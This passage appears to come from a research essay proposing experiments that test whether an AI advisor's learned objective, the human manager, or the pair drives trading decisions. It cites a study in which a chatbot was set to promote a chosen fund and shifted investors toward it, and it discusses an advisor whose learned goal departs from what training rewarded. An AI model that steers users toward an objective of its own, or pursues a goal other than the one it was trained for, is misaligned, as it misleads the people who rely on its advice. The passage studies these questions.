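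Replacing the advisor tests whether its objective matters. If the trades change, the operator-alone model fails. Greubel and colleagues ran a similar test when they randomly chose which fund their chatbot would promote, and investors' choices shifted substantially toward that fund. The experimenter shouldn't announce the replacement, because doing so may also change the manager's trust.

Replacing the manager tests the advisor-only model, which predicts the same trades whoever is in charge. For this test to work, the new manager has to trust the advisor about as much as the old one did. But neither replacement distinguishes the informed-operator model from the pair model.

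The two models make different predictions when the advice is withdrawn. In the pair model, a missing answer removes information but leaves the goal unchanged. If the manager learns the trial's odds some other way, and can work out the expected places, the pair's goal still favours the biotech. The informed-operator model predicts that the manager will go back to the utility, since nobody is recommending anything else. On average, about five such Mondays would be enough to favour the correct model by ten to one.

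If the manager keeps buying for rank with the advisor switched off, the result would fit the pair model's forecast. But the manager may simply have picked up the goal, which would then belong to the manager. A defender of the pair model could answer that the pair no longer exists once the advisor is off, but then the model makes no forecast and the test can't support it.

The environment changes in the last row of the table. At 0.5 the utility has the better expected place, so a pair that wanted what training rewarded would buy it. If the advisor has learned to name volatile shares, it will name the biotech anyway, and a trusting manager will usually buy it. The informed-operator model would then lead by about 1.7 nats a choice, which gives odds of roughly thirty to one after two Mondays. If the advisor names the utility instead, the informed-operator and pair models agree again at 5 per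 cent.

A defender could repair the pair model by giving the pair the goal the advisor learned instead of the one its training rewarded. The lectern condition allows this only if the forecaster identifies the learned goal before seeing the trades. Anyone with access to the advisor can easily do this by asking it about invented weeks with trials at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, without anyone buying anything. After the repair, both models predict 75 per cent.

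The withdrawal test is therefore the one most worth running on people. Greubel and colleagues' experiment didn't run it, because the investors without advice had never used the chatbot. A useful experiment would let people rely on an advisor for months, switch it off without warning, and give them the facts they needed to keep serving the advisor's objective on their own.
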